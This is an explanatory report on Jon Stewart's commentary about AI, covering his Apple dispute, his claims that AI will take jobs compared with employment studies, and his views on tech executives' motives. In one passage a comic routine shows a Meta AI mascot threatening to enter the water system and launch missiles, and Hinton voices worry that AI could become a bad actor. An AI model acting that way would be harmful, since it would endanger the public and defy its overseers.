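# Jon Stewart on AI, jobs and the incentives of tech executives

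## Who Jon Stewart is and where he has talked about AI

Jon Stewart is an American comedian and television host. Since 2024, he has argued that companies will collect most of the gains from artificial intelligence while workers risk losing their jobs. He distrusts what technology executives say about their motives and wants government to oversee them.

Stewart made his name on The Daily Show, a satirical news program on the cable channel Comedy Central. He hosted it from January 1999 to August 2015 and shifted its focus from popular culture to politics and the national news media. The comedian Trevor Noah succeeded him and left in December 2022. After his own departure, Stewart campaigned in Washington for health benefits for 9/11 first responders and for veterans. He returned to television with The Problem with Jon Stewart, which ran for twenty episodes on Apple's streaming service, Apple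 TV+, from September 2021 to April 2023. Each episode covered one issue, such as gun control, the stock market or globalization, and a companion podcast discussed it further. In an October 2021 episode on the working-class economy, he complained that Washington bails out corporations and the rich, then calls help for anyone else socialism. His later argument about AI looks very similar, so he probably drew much of it from this earlier one.

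Stewart returned to The Daily Show in early 2024. *Jon Stewart returns to ‘The Daily Show’ ahead of 2024 election* (Kennedy, 2024) reported that the original plan was for him to host once a week and serve as executive producer through that year's election cycle. He has hosted on Mondays ever since, and the show's correspondents host from Tuesday to Thursday. A typical Monday has a desk monologue on one big subject, then a long interview with somebody who knows about it. The entertainment site Pajiba observed that these Mondays had more or less turned into his Apple show. Comedy Central also releases his interview podcast, The Weekly Show, on Thursdays, and its conversations usually run well over an hour.

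### The dispute with Apple

Apple and Stewart parted ways in October 2023, weeks before he was to start taping a third season. On October 19 the New York Times reported that Stewart had told his staff that Apple executives were worried about possible topics involving China and AI. The same day, the Hollywood Reporter, citing unnamed sources, reported that Apple had told Stewart the two sides had to be "aligned" on the show's topics and that he had refused. Apple then reportedly threatened to cancel the show, and Stewart replied that he was walking away.

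Within a month of the reports, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asking for a staff briefing by December 15 and a public commitment that material critical of the Chinese Communist Party was welcome on Apple's services. The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat both signed the letter, which pointed to Apple's reliance on China as a market and a manufacturing base. That reliance gives the company an obvious reason to be nervous. But the letter is not independent evidence, because the two congressmen were working from the same two news stories. They wrote "if these reports are accurate" and mentioned AI only inside a quotation.

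AppleInsider gave a milder account, citing an anonymous source who said the parting was amicable, though still over topics planned for the season. The site also pointed out that the show had criticized Apple before, so the company could evidently tolerate some criticism.

Stewart first gave his own account of the cancellation in February 2024, on CBS Mornings. Morris (2024) reports in *Jon Stewart confirms Apple canceled his show* that Stewart said he had wanted a place to talk through the election season and had expected Apple to be that place. He said the company did not want him to "say things that might get me in trouble." He mentioned neither China nor AI in those remarks. Morris took them to mean that Apple had feared what Stewart might say during the 2024 elections, which is a fair guess but more specific than Stewart's words.

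On April 1, 2024, Stewart delivered a monologue on AI and jobs and then interviewed Lina Khan (epguides.tv, *Lina Khan*, 2024). Khan then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US competition law. Stewart told her that he had wanted to interview her while he was at Apple, but Apple had asked him not to. *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence* (Morris, 2024) describes this as an invitation to the television show, but on air Stewart mentioned a podcast. He added that Apple would not have let him do even the "dumb thing" on AI that he had just done in the first act, and he asked why such companies were so afraid of having these conversations in public.

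Stewart is the only source for the request about Khan and the veto on the AI segment. Apple declined to comment to the Times in 2023 and did not respond when Fortune asked in April 2024. The Times report also relies on Stewart, since it described what he had told his staff. His account is somewhat more credible because he was already telling colleagues this in October 2023, so he did not make up the AI complaint months later to liven up an interview.

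The accounts also disagree about who ended the show. In one Stewart walked out, and in the other Apple cancelled it. They differ on which subject caused the trouble (China, AI, the election or Khan), though all of these could have done so at once. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Apple wanted a say over the show's topics, including AI, and that Stewart refused. Why AI in particular worried Apple is unknown. Antitrust is a weak explanation for the Khan request, because the Justice Department sued Apple over its smartphone business only in March 2024, after the show had ended, and Khan's agency had no part in the suit.

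The episode gave Stewart firsthand experience of a technology company trying to limit what he could discuss, which lends weight to his later position, but it also gave him a grievance that may have biased it.

### His present employer

Stewart now works for a company whose owners have money from technology. Skydance, run by David Ellison, took over Comedy Central's parent, Paramount, in August 2025. It added Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, and the combined company is called Skydance. Ellison is the son of Larry Ellison, the billionaire co-founder of the software company Oracle, and has worked to build close ties with the Trump administration.

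There was some reason to think Stewart might not last at *The Daily Show*. In 2025, days before the Paramount deal closed, the company cancelled *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, on which Stewart was an executive producer. He rejected Paramount's financial explanation and accused it of submitting to the president. His contract was due to expire in December 2026. Then, on October 19, Skydance announced a two-year extension through December 2028, the longest since his return, according to CP24's *Jon Stewart to stay at 'The Daily Show' through the 2028 election* (2026). He will keep hosting on Mondays and remain an executive producer (Cobb, 2026, *Jon Stewart Will Continue Hosting 'The Daily Show' Through 2028*), and he will also keep his podcast (Keys, 2026, *Jon Stewart staying on at "Daily Show" through 2028*).

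Stewart has joked openly about the owner, Ellison. Boykin-Patterson (2026), in *Jon Stewart Makes Major Announcement on His ‘Daily Show’ Future*, recalls an October 2025 podcast in which he sarcastically proposed that Ellison should simply own all the media companies. Around the same time, he told New Yorker editor David Remnick that he felt torn about staying, and that you do the job "until they tell you to leave." Ray (2026), in *Jon Stewart Stuns ‘Daily Show’ Crowd by Shouting Out Saudi Crown Prince*, reported that a week after the renewal Stewart joked on air about Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, a major Skydance investor.

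The company also has its own interest in leaving him alone. The news site Semafor reported in August 2026 that Paramount executives saw The Daily Show and the cartoon South Park as the two properties keeping them relevant on social media. All this suggests that Stewart has considerable freedom to criticize tech owners, including his own. The jokes that aired don't prove it, because other segments may have been blocked. At Apple, the public learned about the blocked material only after he had left.

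### The main appearances

Some of these are full interviews and others are monologues. In June 2024, Stewart was the guest on a podcast about the entertainment business.

| Date | Program | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2024 | The Daily Show | Lina Khan |
| June 2024 | The Town with Matthew Belloni | Stewart himself |
| October 6, 2025 | The Daily Show | Tristan Harris |
| October 9, 2025 | The Weekly Show | Geoffrey Hinton |
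| March 11, 2026 | The Weekly Show | Sarah Shoker and Paul Scharre |
| April 22, 2026 | The Weekly Show | Daron Acemoglu and David Autor |
| September 21, 2026 | The Daily Show | (monologue) |
| October 5, 2026 | The Daily Show | (monologue) |
| November 30, 2026 | The Daily Show | (monologue) |

*Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI* (Berger, 2024) covers the June 2024 conversation. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. Hinton is the computer scientist often called the godfather of AI. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Stewart recorded with Hinton two days after the Harris interview, so he devoted both of his programs to AI that week.

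Shoker and Scharre study military uses of AI, and Comedy Central's *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart* links their episode to reports of AI-powered weapons in the strikes on Iran. A week later, Stewart talked to the researcher Renée DiResta and the journalist Casey Newton about social media algorithms and Silicon Valley's turn to the right, which are related to this topic but not quite part of it. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and Autor are economists at MIT (2026), and they talked with Stewart about the future of work.

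Nobody in the right-hand column was running an AI company at the time. Stewart's audience has seen AI company executives mainly in clips his staff picked.

### Reading a position out of comedy

The show's clips are the first evidence to treat with care. *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story*, AV Club's review of the April 2024 monologue, explains that the show's editors make montages of executives repeating the same talking points until the repetition looks absurd. Stewart played clips of the heads of Microsoft, Facebook and Google praising AI, including Google's Sundar Pichai ranking it above fire and electricity, and replied with an obscene insult addressed to fire. The joke is good but contains no argument. The montage shows that the executives said these things in public, but not what they said next or whether they hedged, because an editor would cut a hedge.

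Stewart's exaggerations are harder to interpret because he uses the same tone for jokes that make a point and jokes that don't. AV Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession* describes one of each from September 21, 2026. In the first, Stewart played clips of conservative officials and commentators dismissing worries that AI would use up resources, replace workers and break into computer systems. He asked what they would say if the AI were named Pedro instead of Claude, Anthropic's model, then cut to the same people saying that immigrants take resources and jobs. He was accusing them of a double standard, a claim people can agree or disagree with. The later joke made no serious argument. Stewart played clips of Donald Trump slurring his words and struggling with a bottle of water, and concluded that Trump does not support AI, he *is* AI.

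Stewart sometimes exaggerates to mean the opposite of what he appears to propose. In his November 30 monologue, according to AV Club's *Jon Stewart attempts to get to the bottom of the NVIDIA scandal*, he stacked up a globe, some toy soldiers and a stand-in for the chipmaker Nvidia, with everything resting on its chief executive, Jensen Huang. If civilization really depends on a few such people, he said, we should wrap them in bubble wrap and make them live underground. He was taking to its logical conclusion a claim he considers absurd, that everything depends on a handful of AI companies and a single chip supplier.

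The October 5 monologue mixed serious argument and comedy even more closely. Stewart asked why the country could not slow AI down instead of letting people with a conflict of interest regulate it. Then a cartoon mascot for Meta's AI agent interrupted him and eventually threatened to get into the water system and launch missiles. AV Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* treats the question and the threats as one routine, which is reasonable for a review. But only the question belongs in an account of what Stewart thinks, because the threats were jokes rather than predictions.

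Some of the claims about AI on The Daily Show come from guests or correspondents rather than Stewart. According to the episode summary in The Daily Show's *October 6, 2025* (2025), Harris and Stewart discussed a 13% drop in entry-level work because of AI. That statistic comes from a guest interview, and its accuracy depends on the research behind it, though a viewer might well remember it as Stewart's own claim. Even if Stewart nodded along or asked a follow-up that assumed the number, that would not make it his finding. Welch (2026), in *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs*, covered a segment mocking a White House summit with AI executives. The article came out on a Thursday, and correspondents host in midweek, so the segment was most likely theirs.

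The podcast is usually the better guide to what Stewart believes, because he has more than an hour and doesn't have to deliver a monologue. But he mostly asks questions there, and a leading question is weaker evidence of his views than a direct statement.

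## His argument that AI takes jobs, and the employment evidence

Stewart thinks companies promote AI to the public as a way to improve everyone's life but will mostly use it to employ fewer people. He first made this argument at length in his April 1, 2024, monologue, and most of what he has said since about AI and work builds on it.

### The April 2024 monologue

Stewart opened by discussing misinformation. iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip Jon Stewart says Apple wouldn't let him* describes his examples, which included a faked picture of Biden bound in a truck bed, which Donald Trump shared, and phone calls that imitated Biden's voice to urge Democrats not to vote. Stewart said that AI would only make it harder to separate fact from fiction, but that luckily the people in charge of it had promised it would make everything much better.

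TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI ‘Bait and Switch’* recounts that he then played clips of AI's promoters saying it would address climate change and help scientists cure, prevent and manage all diseases. He gave them the benefit of the doubt and asked, "What are we using it for now?" He then played a clip of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, bragging about an AI program that helps make toast. Stewart suggested that AI should work on disease and the climate while humans kept things running.

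Stewart picked about the silliest use of AI he could find for the toast joke, so it is poor evidence of what AI can do. But the joke does separate the promised benefits from the products, which sets up the "bait and switch" of TheWrap's headline, in which people are promised a cure for disease and lose their jobs instead. Stewart said earlier technological advances also promised a life without drudgery, but "the reality is they come for our jobs."

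To show that the switch is deliberate, he played clips in which, he said, the truth slips out. One speaker called employees a "tax." Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called AI systems "fundamentally labor-replacing tools."

Stewart also challenged two common reassurances, that AI will create new jobs, such as prompt engineer, and that workers can retrain. He renamed the prompt engineer, who writes instructions for an AI system, "text question guy" and argued that AI could easily replace him too. On retraining, he showed a montage of six presidents, from George H.W. Bush to Biden, promising that workers who lost their jobs to technology could learn to work with it. He concluded that the life people are used to is "no match for the promise of more profits and new markets," whether the cause is industrialization, globalization or AI.

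Without the jokes, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Earlier waves of technology and trade came with a promise of easier lives and cost many workers their jobs.
2. AI's promoters make the same promise, and some of them admit that they want to replace labor.
3. New kinds of jobs and retraining won't rescue the workers who lose out.
4. So AI will take jobs, and the people who hold them now will bear the loss.

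Stewart's argument isn't silly, but the clips prove less than he needs. They show that some executives want to replace workers, not that they will succeed. The montage shows six presidents promising retraining, but viewers have to know already that it disappointed. History also only partly supports him. Technology has destroyed many jobs, yet most working-age adults still have one, so new work must have replaced the old. Stewart needs some reason to think AI will be worse than earlier technologies.

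### The claim about speed

Stewart bases his argument on speed. In June 2024 he told Matthew Belloni, host of the entertainment-business podcast The Town, that AI would "decimate labor in a way we haven't seen." Berger reports that Stewart compared this to the damage the industrial and automotive revolutions did to blue-collar work, but said AI would do it "in a week" once it came online. He guessed that companies were holding back versions "frighteningly capable of replacing 70% of the labor force." He also warned that film development executives would not be safe, and complained that people were helping to destroy themselves because AI learns from their work how to do it more efficiently.

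The week is obviously an exaggeration. The 70% figure is harder to excuse, because Stewart seems to have meant it, gave no source and was talking about products that nobody outside the companies could examine. He did add that the upheaval was "not inevitable," although preventing it would take a lot.

Stewart put the point more carefully to Geoffrey Hinton in October 2025. The Industrial Revolution and globalization disrupted the workforce over decades, he said, and AI would do so in a "really collapsed time frame." Hinton called this very probable, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said most people expect AI to replace "mundane intellectual labor," but acknowledged that some economists disagree.

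Speed matters to the argument because people can adjust to slow changes. If an occupation shrinks over forty years, few workers have to leave early, and their children can choose other work. A decline over four years forces people to start again in the middle of their careers.

### The comparison with immigration

The Daily Show returned to the topic on October 6, 2025, with Tristan Harris. TVmaze's summary of the episode, *Tristan Harris*, covers AI's effect on entry-level work, tech companies' tendency to put being first to market ahead of safety, and the risk that relying on AI stunts people's development.

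In remarks that Fortune (2026) published in February, Harris argued that anyone who worries about immigrants taking jobs should worry much more about AI. He likened AI to "millions of new digital immigrants" with Nobel-level ability who work for less than the minimum wage, a comparison Stewart would also use.

Stewart's version was the "Pedro" routine of September 21, 2026. AV Club names Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Fox News personalities among the people in its clips. Harris was ranking two threats to workers, whereas Stewart was only pointing out a double standard. His accusation seems fair if the people in the clips really do object to immigration because of jobs. But it can't show that AI takes jobs. A viewer who thinks the fear of immigrants is overblown could conclude from the routine that the fear of AI is overblown too.

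### What Acemoglu and Autor told him

Stewart got a more thorough analysis from Daron Acemoglu and David Autor on The Weekly Show in April 2026. Autor explains that labor demand is "derived demand": a firm hires people because it can't make what it sells without them, and it would be just as willing to operate without them if it could (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). This fits Stewart's reading of the clips but makes them less shocking, because any ordinary firm would like to produce the same amount with fewer workers.

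Firms that hope to replace workers with machines often don't manage to. Autor's example was numerically controlled machines, which are factory tools that follow a program. Manufacturers expected them to replace skilled workers but ended up turning those workers into programmers. Autor thought AI might be different. Older computers could only follow precise rules, which protected any job whose rules nobody could write down. AI infers rules from examples, so it can take on many more tasks.

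Autor used two occupations to show that the speed of automation depends on what a firm has to replace. One was long-haul truck driving, a frequently discussed example, which he said employs about 3.5 million people in the United States. Even if a perfect self-driving truck went on sale tomorrow, firms wouldn't discard their existing trucks, so the switch would take decades. A labor market can cope with losing a couple of percent of an occupation each year, because older workers retire and fewer new ones join.

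Call centers employ about as many people, mostly women and at lower pay, and those jobs could disappear much faster because the work is entirely cognitive. Autor expected some to survive, with a smaller group of better-paid specialists taking the hardest calls and AI handling the rest. He thought software might split in a similar way, with a few highly paid experts and a large number of people who build simple apps with AI and earn about what Uber drivers do. So Stewart's claim about speed holds for some office work but not for jobs tied to expensive equipment, and his statement on The Town that "It's coming for everybody" is too simple.

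Autor also thought Stewart should worry less about jobs running out than about jobs no longer requiring expertise. A country where everyone carries boxes from delivery trucks to front doors could have full employment, as could one where everyone provides medical care, but the medical workers would earn far more. Automation lowers the value of old expertise, while new kinds of work create demand for new expertise. Autor pointed to the country's roughly 250,000 data scientists, who earn a median of about $120,000 in a job that didn't exist twenty years ago. But most of the new work of the past forty years has gone to highly educated people, and most American adults have no college degree.

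Autor mostly agreed with Stewart about the history. He said Britain eventually benefited from the Industrial Revolution, but most people who were there at the start did not. Steelworkers don't become doctors in middle age. After cheap Chinese imports hit American manufacturing in the 2000s, places eventually recovered, but individuals recovered much less. This supports Stewart's doubts about retraining better than the montage of presidents did.

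Acemoglu described a scenario worse than anything in the historical record, which he called "Armageddon", in which every occupation shrinks at once and displaced workers have no other work to move into. Earlier shocks hit a few occupations at a time. When power looms arrived, British weavers lost about two-thirds of their earnings, but they could still find unskilled work in factories. If AI replaced 3.5 million customer service representatives while the rest of the economy boomed, they too could find other work, perhaps for somewhat less money.

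He did not expect it any time soon, though he couldn't rule it out within five years. He said AI models still couldn't do the whole job in most white-collar occupations, and that there had been no mass layoffs so far, though hiring may have slowed somewhat.

### Where the 13% comes from

The best-known study of AI and jobs describes that slowdown in hiring, and it is almost certainly the source of the 13% in the Harris interview. TVmaze gives the figure as a drop in "entry-level work" and doesn't name a study or the person who cited it. But three Stanford economists had published a 13% estimate less than two months earlier, and Fortune's article on Harris attributes the same number to a Stanford payroll study.

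The economists use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They follow the same firms month by month, in a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They rank occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with, and compare employment by exposure and age. The affected group is workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations such as software development and customer service.

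The headline number has changed twice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) explains that the original 13% was a relative decline, estimated after adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm. The November 2025 version added two more months of data and raised the figure to 16%. The August 2026 revision uses a simpler measure, which gives 19%. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. For every 100 jobs they held in the exposed occupations at the start, 89 remained, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the rest.

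On the new measure, the gap grew by four points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The 13% figure used the old measure, so it can't be compared directly with the 19%.

TVmaze's wording therefore exaggerates. The 13% figure compares two groups of young workers. It isn't a count of lost jobs, and it doesn't cover entry-level work as a whole. Among all 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample, employment was about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. Fortune made a different mistake when it wrote that AI "is causing" the decline. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

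The researchers have decent reasons to suspect AI. The employment gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and higher interest rates. It appears mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Interest rates alone wouldn't produce that pattern. But the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. The sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy.

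### The search for a broader effect

Stewart's larger claim is about labor in general, and the evidence so far is against it. In October 2025, Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* reported no relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI came into wide use. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, from the same research team, adds that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady for 33 months.

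One of the researchers, Molly Kinder of Brookings, described the study in the institution's *Are students and workers ready for AI?* (2025) as a check on whether the house was on fire, not a forecast. Workplaces often take years to reorganize around a new technology. She made an exception for the youngest workers, whose job market had seen more disruption, though she couldn't tell whether AI was responsible.

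A year later, in its update of October 14, 2026, the lab again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale and Stanford studies mostly agree. The Stanford economists' first finding is that AI has not caused widespread job losses. In their sample, total employment rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4%. Young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the labor force, so they can do badly without noticeably changing the national figures.

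Studies of recent graduates are harder to reconcile. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found none. Graduates did no worse than in earlier summers, and no worse relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job did not change the result. Yet *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the most AI-exposed majors saw their initial employment fall by five percentage points and their earnings by 13%. (That this is also 13% is a coincidence.)

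Both findings could be correct. Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates in general, while the Census paper covers only those most exposed to AI. Some of the lost earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

AI might also be affecting pay more than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found slower real wage growth after 2023 in those that use AI heavily, with no detectable change in employment. Low earners fared worst, and top earners saw no significant effect. By contrast, the Stanford economists found a change in employment but not in base pay. If Apollo's finding is right, Acemoglu's warning to Stewart that wages would stagnate was more accurate than Stewart's warning about jobs.

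### The evidence at the end of 2026

The largest estimate of missing jobs came out in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report estimated white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar jobs had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place," rather than losing their jobs.

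The 1.5 million figure is more an upper limit on AI's share than an estimate of it. It is based on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace, and the researchers list higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The wider job market was weak that autumn but had not collapsed. Gould's *A weakening labor market* reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs on net in November and that unemployment was 4.0%.

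The August 2026 Stanford revision is probably the best single piece of evidence, because it uses payroll records and tests several rival explanations. It supports a narrower claim than Stewart's. AI seems to be making it harder for young people to start careers in the jobs it can automate. Stewart usually talks about people losing work they already have and a way of life they're accustomed to, but experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. As a group, the development executives he warned in 2024 are not the ones in trouble so far. The data show no effect on anything close to 70% of the labor force.

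The change in employment has so far been slower than Stewart's week but faster than the decades that industrialization took. Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen by about 3% a year since ChatGPT appeared, slightly faster than the couple of percent that Autor thought a labor market could absorb. Largely as he described, fewer new people are entering these occupations. This protects the workers who already have these jobs, but the young people who would have joined them must look elsewhere, often for less money if the Census paper is right.

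## His argument about executives' motives and who gains

Stewart thinks tech executives know that AI will hurt workers. He says they tell the public that AI will free everyone from toil, but tell investors that it will free companies from paying people. His main evidence is a quotation calling labor a "tax," which he has used at least four times.

### Where the "tax" comes from

The quotation comes from Brian Chesky, chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb. Cracked's *Jon Stewart Finally Tackles A.I. After Apple Banned Him* names him as the speaker in the clip that Stewart played in April 2024. Chesky made the remark in 2023 on a podcast hosted by the investor Jason Calacanis. Neubauer's *Airbnb CEO predicts AI will pave the way for 'millions of startups'* reports his estimate that AI would make Airbnb's engineers 30% more productive within a year "without the tax of more people."

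Stewart has since repeated the line from memory, and it has drifted:

| Date | Wording | Speaker | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "without the tax of more people" | Chesky, in a clip | Calacanis's podcast |
| June 2024 | "without the tack of labor" | "they" | Shareholders |
| April 2026 | "without the tax of human labor" | "a gentleman" | His investors |
| June 2026 | "without the tax of labor" | An AI "oligarch" whose name Stewart couldn't remember | Other tech executives and shareholders |

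Berger prints "tack," which is almost certainly a mishearing of "tax." The 2026 versions come from Stewart's podcasts with the economists Acemoglu and Autor (The Singju Post) and with the historian Quinn Slobodian (The Singju Post (2026)).

Some of the differences between Stewart's version and the original are harmless, but others help his case. Chesky runs a company that uses AI rather than one that builds it, and he was speaking on a public podcast. Calacanis is an investor, which makes "talking to his investors" an understandable slip. The change from "more people" to "labor" is more serious. Chesky was talking about growing without hiring, while Stewart's version sounds like cutting existing workers. Chesky's words fit the employment evidence better, because so far the young people companies don't hire seem worse off than the experienced workers they keep.

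Chesky may have been thinking less about wages than about the extra meetings and management that come with each new hire, which founders constantly complain about. Euronews (2023) took him to mean the "tax" of hiring people, which could cover both wages and this added work. In the same conversation, he predicted both that AI would create millions of startups and that it would be "wildly disruptive" for some people.

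Chesky has also become less confident about the savings. Skift's *Airbnb's Chesky on AI Cutting Jobs* reports that when CNBC later asked him whether AI had changed his hiring plans, he answered, "Not as much as I thought." He said a given job needs fewer people, but he expected faster growth to make up for that.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is a bigger problem for the claim about two audiences, because he constantly warns the public about the job losses that the industry is supposedly hiding from workers. Acemoglu told Stewart that Amodei is one of the most vocal people on what AI will do to the workforce, and Autor said he was "raising the alarm."

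Warning about lost jobs may also be a way to advertise to employers. Acemoglu lends this some support by linking predictions of rapid job loss to trillions of dollars of investment. But in that case workers and investors are hearing the same message, which isn't what Stewart alleges. His claim that executives emphasize AI's benefits in public has better support, since the clips in his April 2024 monologue show them making promises about disease and the climate.

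### What he thinks they want

Stewart doesn't think money fully explains the executives' behavior. In October 2025 he told Geoffrey Hinton his theory that the heads of the big tech companies all want to be "the next emperor" and are fighting over it like gods on Mount Olympus. He considered Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, more ideological than the rest. He said Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, just want "to be the guy."

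Hinton said there was, sadly, "quite a lot of truth" in this, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), though he hadn't worried about it while he worked at Google. He said Google kept its early chatbots private because it was afraid of what they might say, and that OpenAI then released ChatGPT because whoever went first stood to make a huge amount of money. That explanation involves competition and greed, but it doesn't require anyone to want to rule the world. When Stewart asked whether people kept going because the possibilities were too good or because the money was, Hinton chose "the money and the power."

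Stewart also told Hinton that he feared the owners of AI more than AI itself, because an owner shapes what a model does and might be a narcissist or a megalomaniac. Hinton agreed that misuse was the more urgent danger, and gave the example of somebody using detailed data about American citizens to corrupt the midterm elections. Stewart compared this to ultra-processed food. A chef adds some butter to make you eat more, he said, while a food lab works out how to get past your brain, and AI could do with language what the lab does with food.

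Hinton thought the owners had less control than this suggests, because the training that shapes a model's behavior is fairly superficial and someone else can retrain the same model to behave differently. He also feared that AI itself could become a bad actor, which Stewart admitted he found harder to grasp.

His example of a frightening owner was Thiel. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat had asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for a long time. Stewart said this felt "more frightening to me than AI itself." In April 2026, Stewart raised the question of whether the human race should continue to exist and said that Altman "took a 5-second pause." The sentence is garbled in the transcript, so he might have been imagining how Altman would react, but more likely he was remembering the Thiel interview and named the wrong man. His 2025 account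 of Thiel is more reliable because he named the interviewer and quoted the question.

The mistake matters because Stewart had called Thiel an ideologue and Altman merely ambitious. A pause is weak evidence about either man anyway. Thiel explained that there were a lot of questions in the question, which is a strange answer but doesn't suggest that he plans to end humanity.

In April 2026 Stewart asked whether the industry's agenda was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, or "to own the operating system of our society." Acemoglu said it was both. He said people in the industry win respect by seeming close to AGI, and he thought this obsession with AGI pushed them toward automation.

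Acemoglu used the economist David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage to explain the danger to workers. If you are better than your neighbor at both making wine and podcasting, your time is still limited, so you make the wine and leave the podcasting to him. An AI that does everything better and cheaply isn't limited in this way, so there may be no work left for the neighbor. Acemoglu didn't expect this anytime soon. Autor doubted that even AGI would put everyone out of work, because many problems are about who has control. If he used an AGI to design a better MIT, he said, MIT would not reorganize itself tomorrow.

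The economists disagreed more sharply about tech executives. Autor said he didn't think most of the "tech bros" were evil, though he wouldn't name the exceptions. He thought Amodei would be very interested if somebody showed him how to build pro-worker AI, the economists' term for AI that extends what workers can do instead of replacing them. Stewart joked that he and Autor were going to have a problem. Acemoglu said the companies weren't interested because they were preoccupied with AGI.

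But neither economist's argument requires executives to have bad motives. If an industry rewards its members for automating everything, well-meaning executives will automate a great deal. Stewart could drop his talk of emperors and keep most of his argument about who gets hurt.

### From employers to political power

By 2026 Stewart worried as much about political power as about jobs. He told Acemoglu and Autor that splitting the atom could power the world or blow it up, and asked which people had tried first. He thought the realistic worry was that governments and individuals would use AI to gain an advantage. As an example he pointed to Palantir, which he said gathers information on undocumented immigrants for the government. Even Autor, the more optimistic guest, called AI "God's gift to authoritarians." Acemoglu added that war had made the worst use of nuclear physics more likely, and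 that Silicon Valley creates a similar mood when it insists that China will win unless the companies can do whatever they want.

Slobodian spoke with Stewart in June 2026 about *Muskism*, a book he co-wrote about Musk. Stewart said the country runs on two operating systems, representative democracy and capitalism, that have always been slightly at odds. Slobodian said the two were compatible in Henry Ford's time because employers, under pressure from organized workers, offered raises, long-term jobs and union contracts. By contrast, he said, Musk's companies avoid unions and have forgotten that they need workers' consent.

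Stewart said that tech leaders who now talk about sharing their wealth with the public are looking for "revolution insurance." Slobodian agreed, but said Ford had wanted the same thing and that there are worse ways to organize a society.

In April Stewart had said that the companies that laid electric lines and fiber-optic cable had no ideology, unlike the people building AI. When he spoke with Slobodian, he brought up Ford's sympathy for Mussolini and Hitler, so he evidently knows that industrialists with alarming politics are not new.

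Slobodian was also more careful than Stewart about what Musk has taken from the public. Tesla got a government loan of nearly $500 million in 2009, and SpaceX grew by serving the military's need for satellites. But SpaceX also cut the cost of putting things in orbit by more than 90% over two decades, so the government benefited too. He thought critics, himself and Stewart included, talk too much about how evil these people are and too little about where their power comes from.

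One answer is voting stock. Slobodian explained that tech founders often keep shares with ten or twenty times as many votes as the ones they sell, and he expected Musk to control 85% of the votes needed to remove him from SpaceX once it went public. This argument is stronger than the one about emperors, because a founder nobody can remove is a problem even if he is decent.

Stewart returned to motives on November 18, 2026, with Gil Durán, who wrote *The Nerd Reich: Big Tech, Trump & Fascism*. *Tech Fascism Has Come for American Democracy* (Marx, 2026) had interviewed Durán that August about tech billionaires who want to combine corporate and political power. Stewart asked him whether this was "a purposeful threat to democracy, yes?" The "yes?" makes it fairly clear which answer Stewart expected, but he also asked whether the billionaires had made specific moves that revealed their motivation.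 The quotation comes from *'Capitalism Has Declared War On Democracy'* (Christy, 2026), a hostile article on a conservative site that monitors the media.

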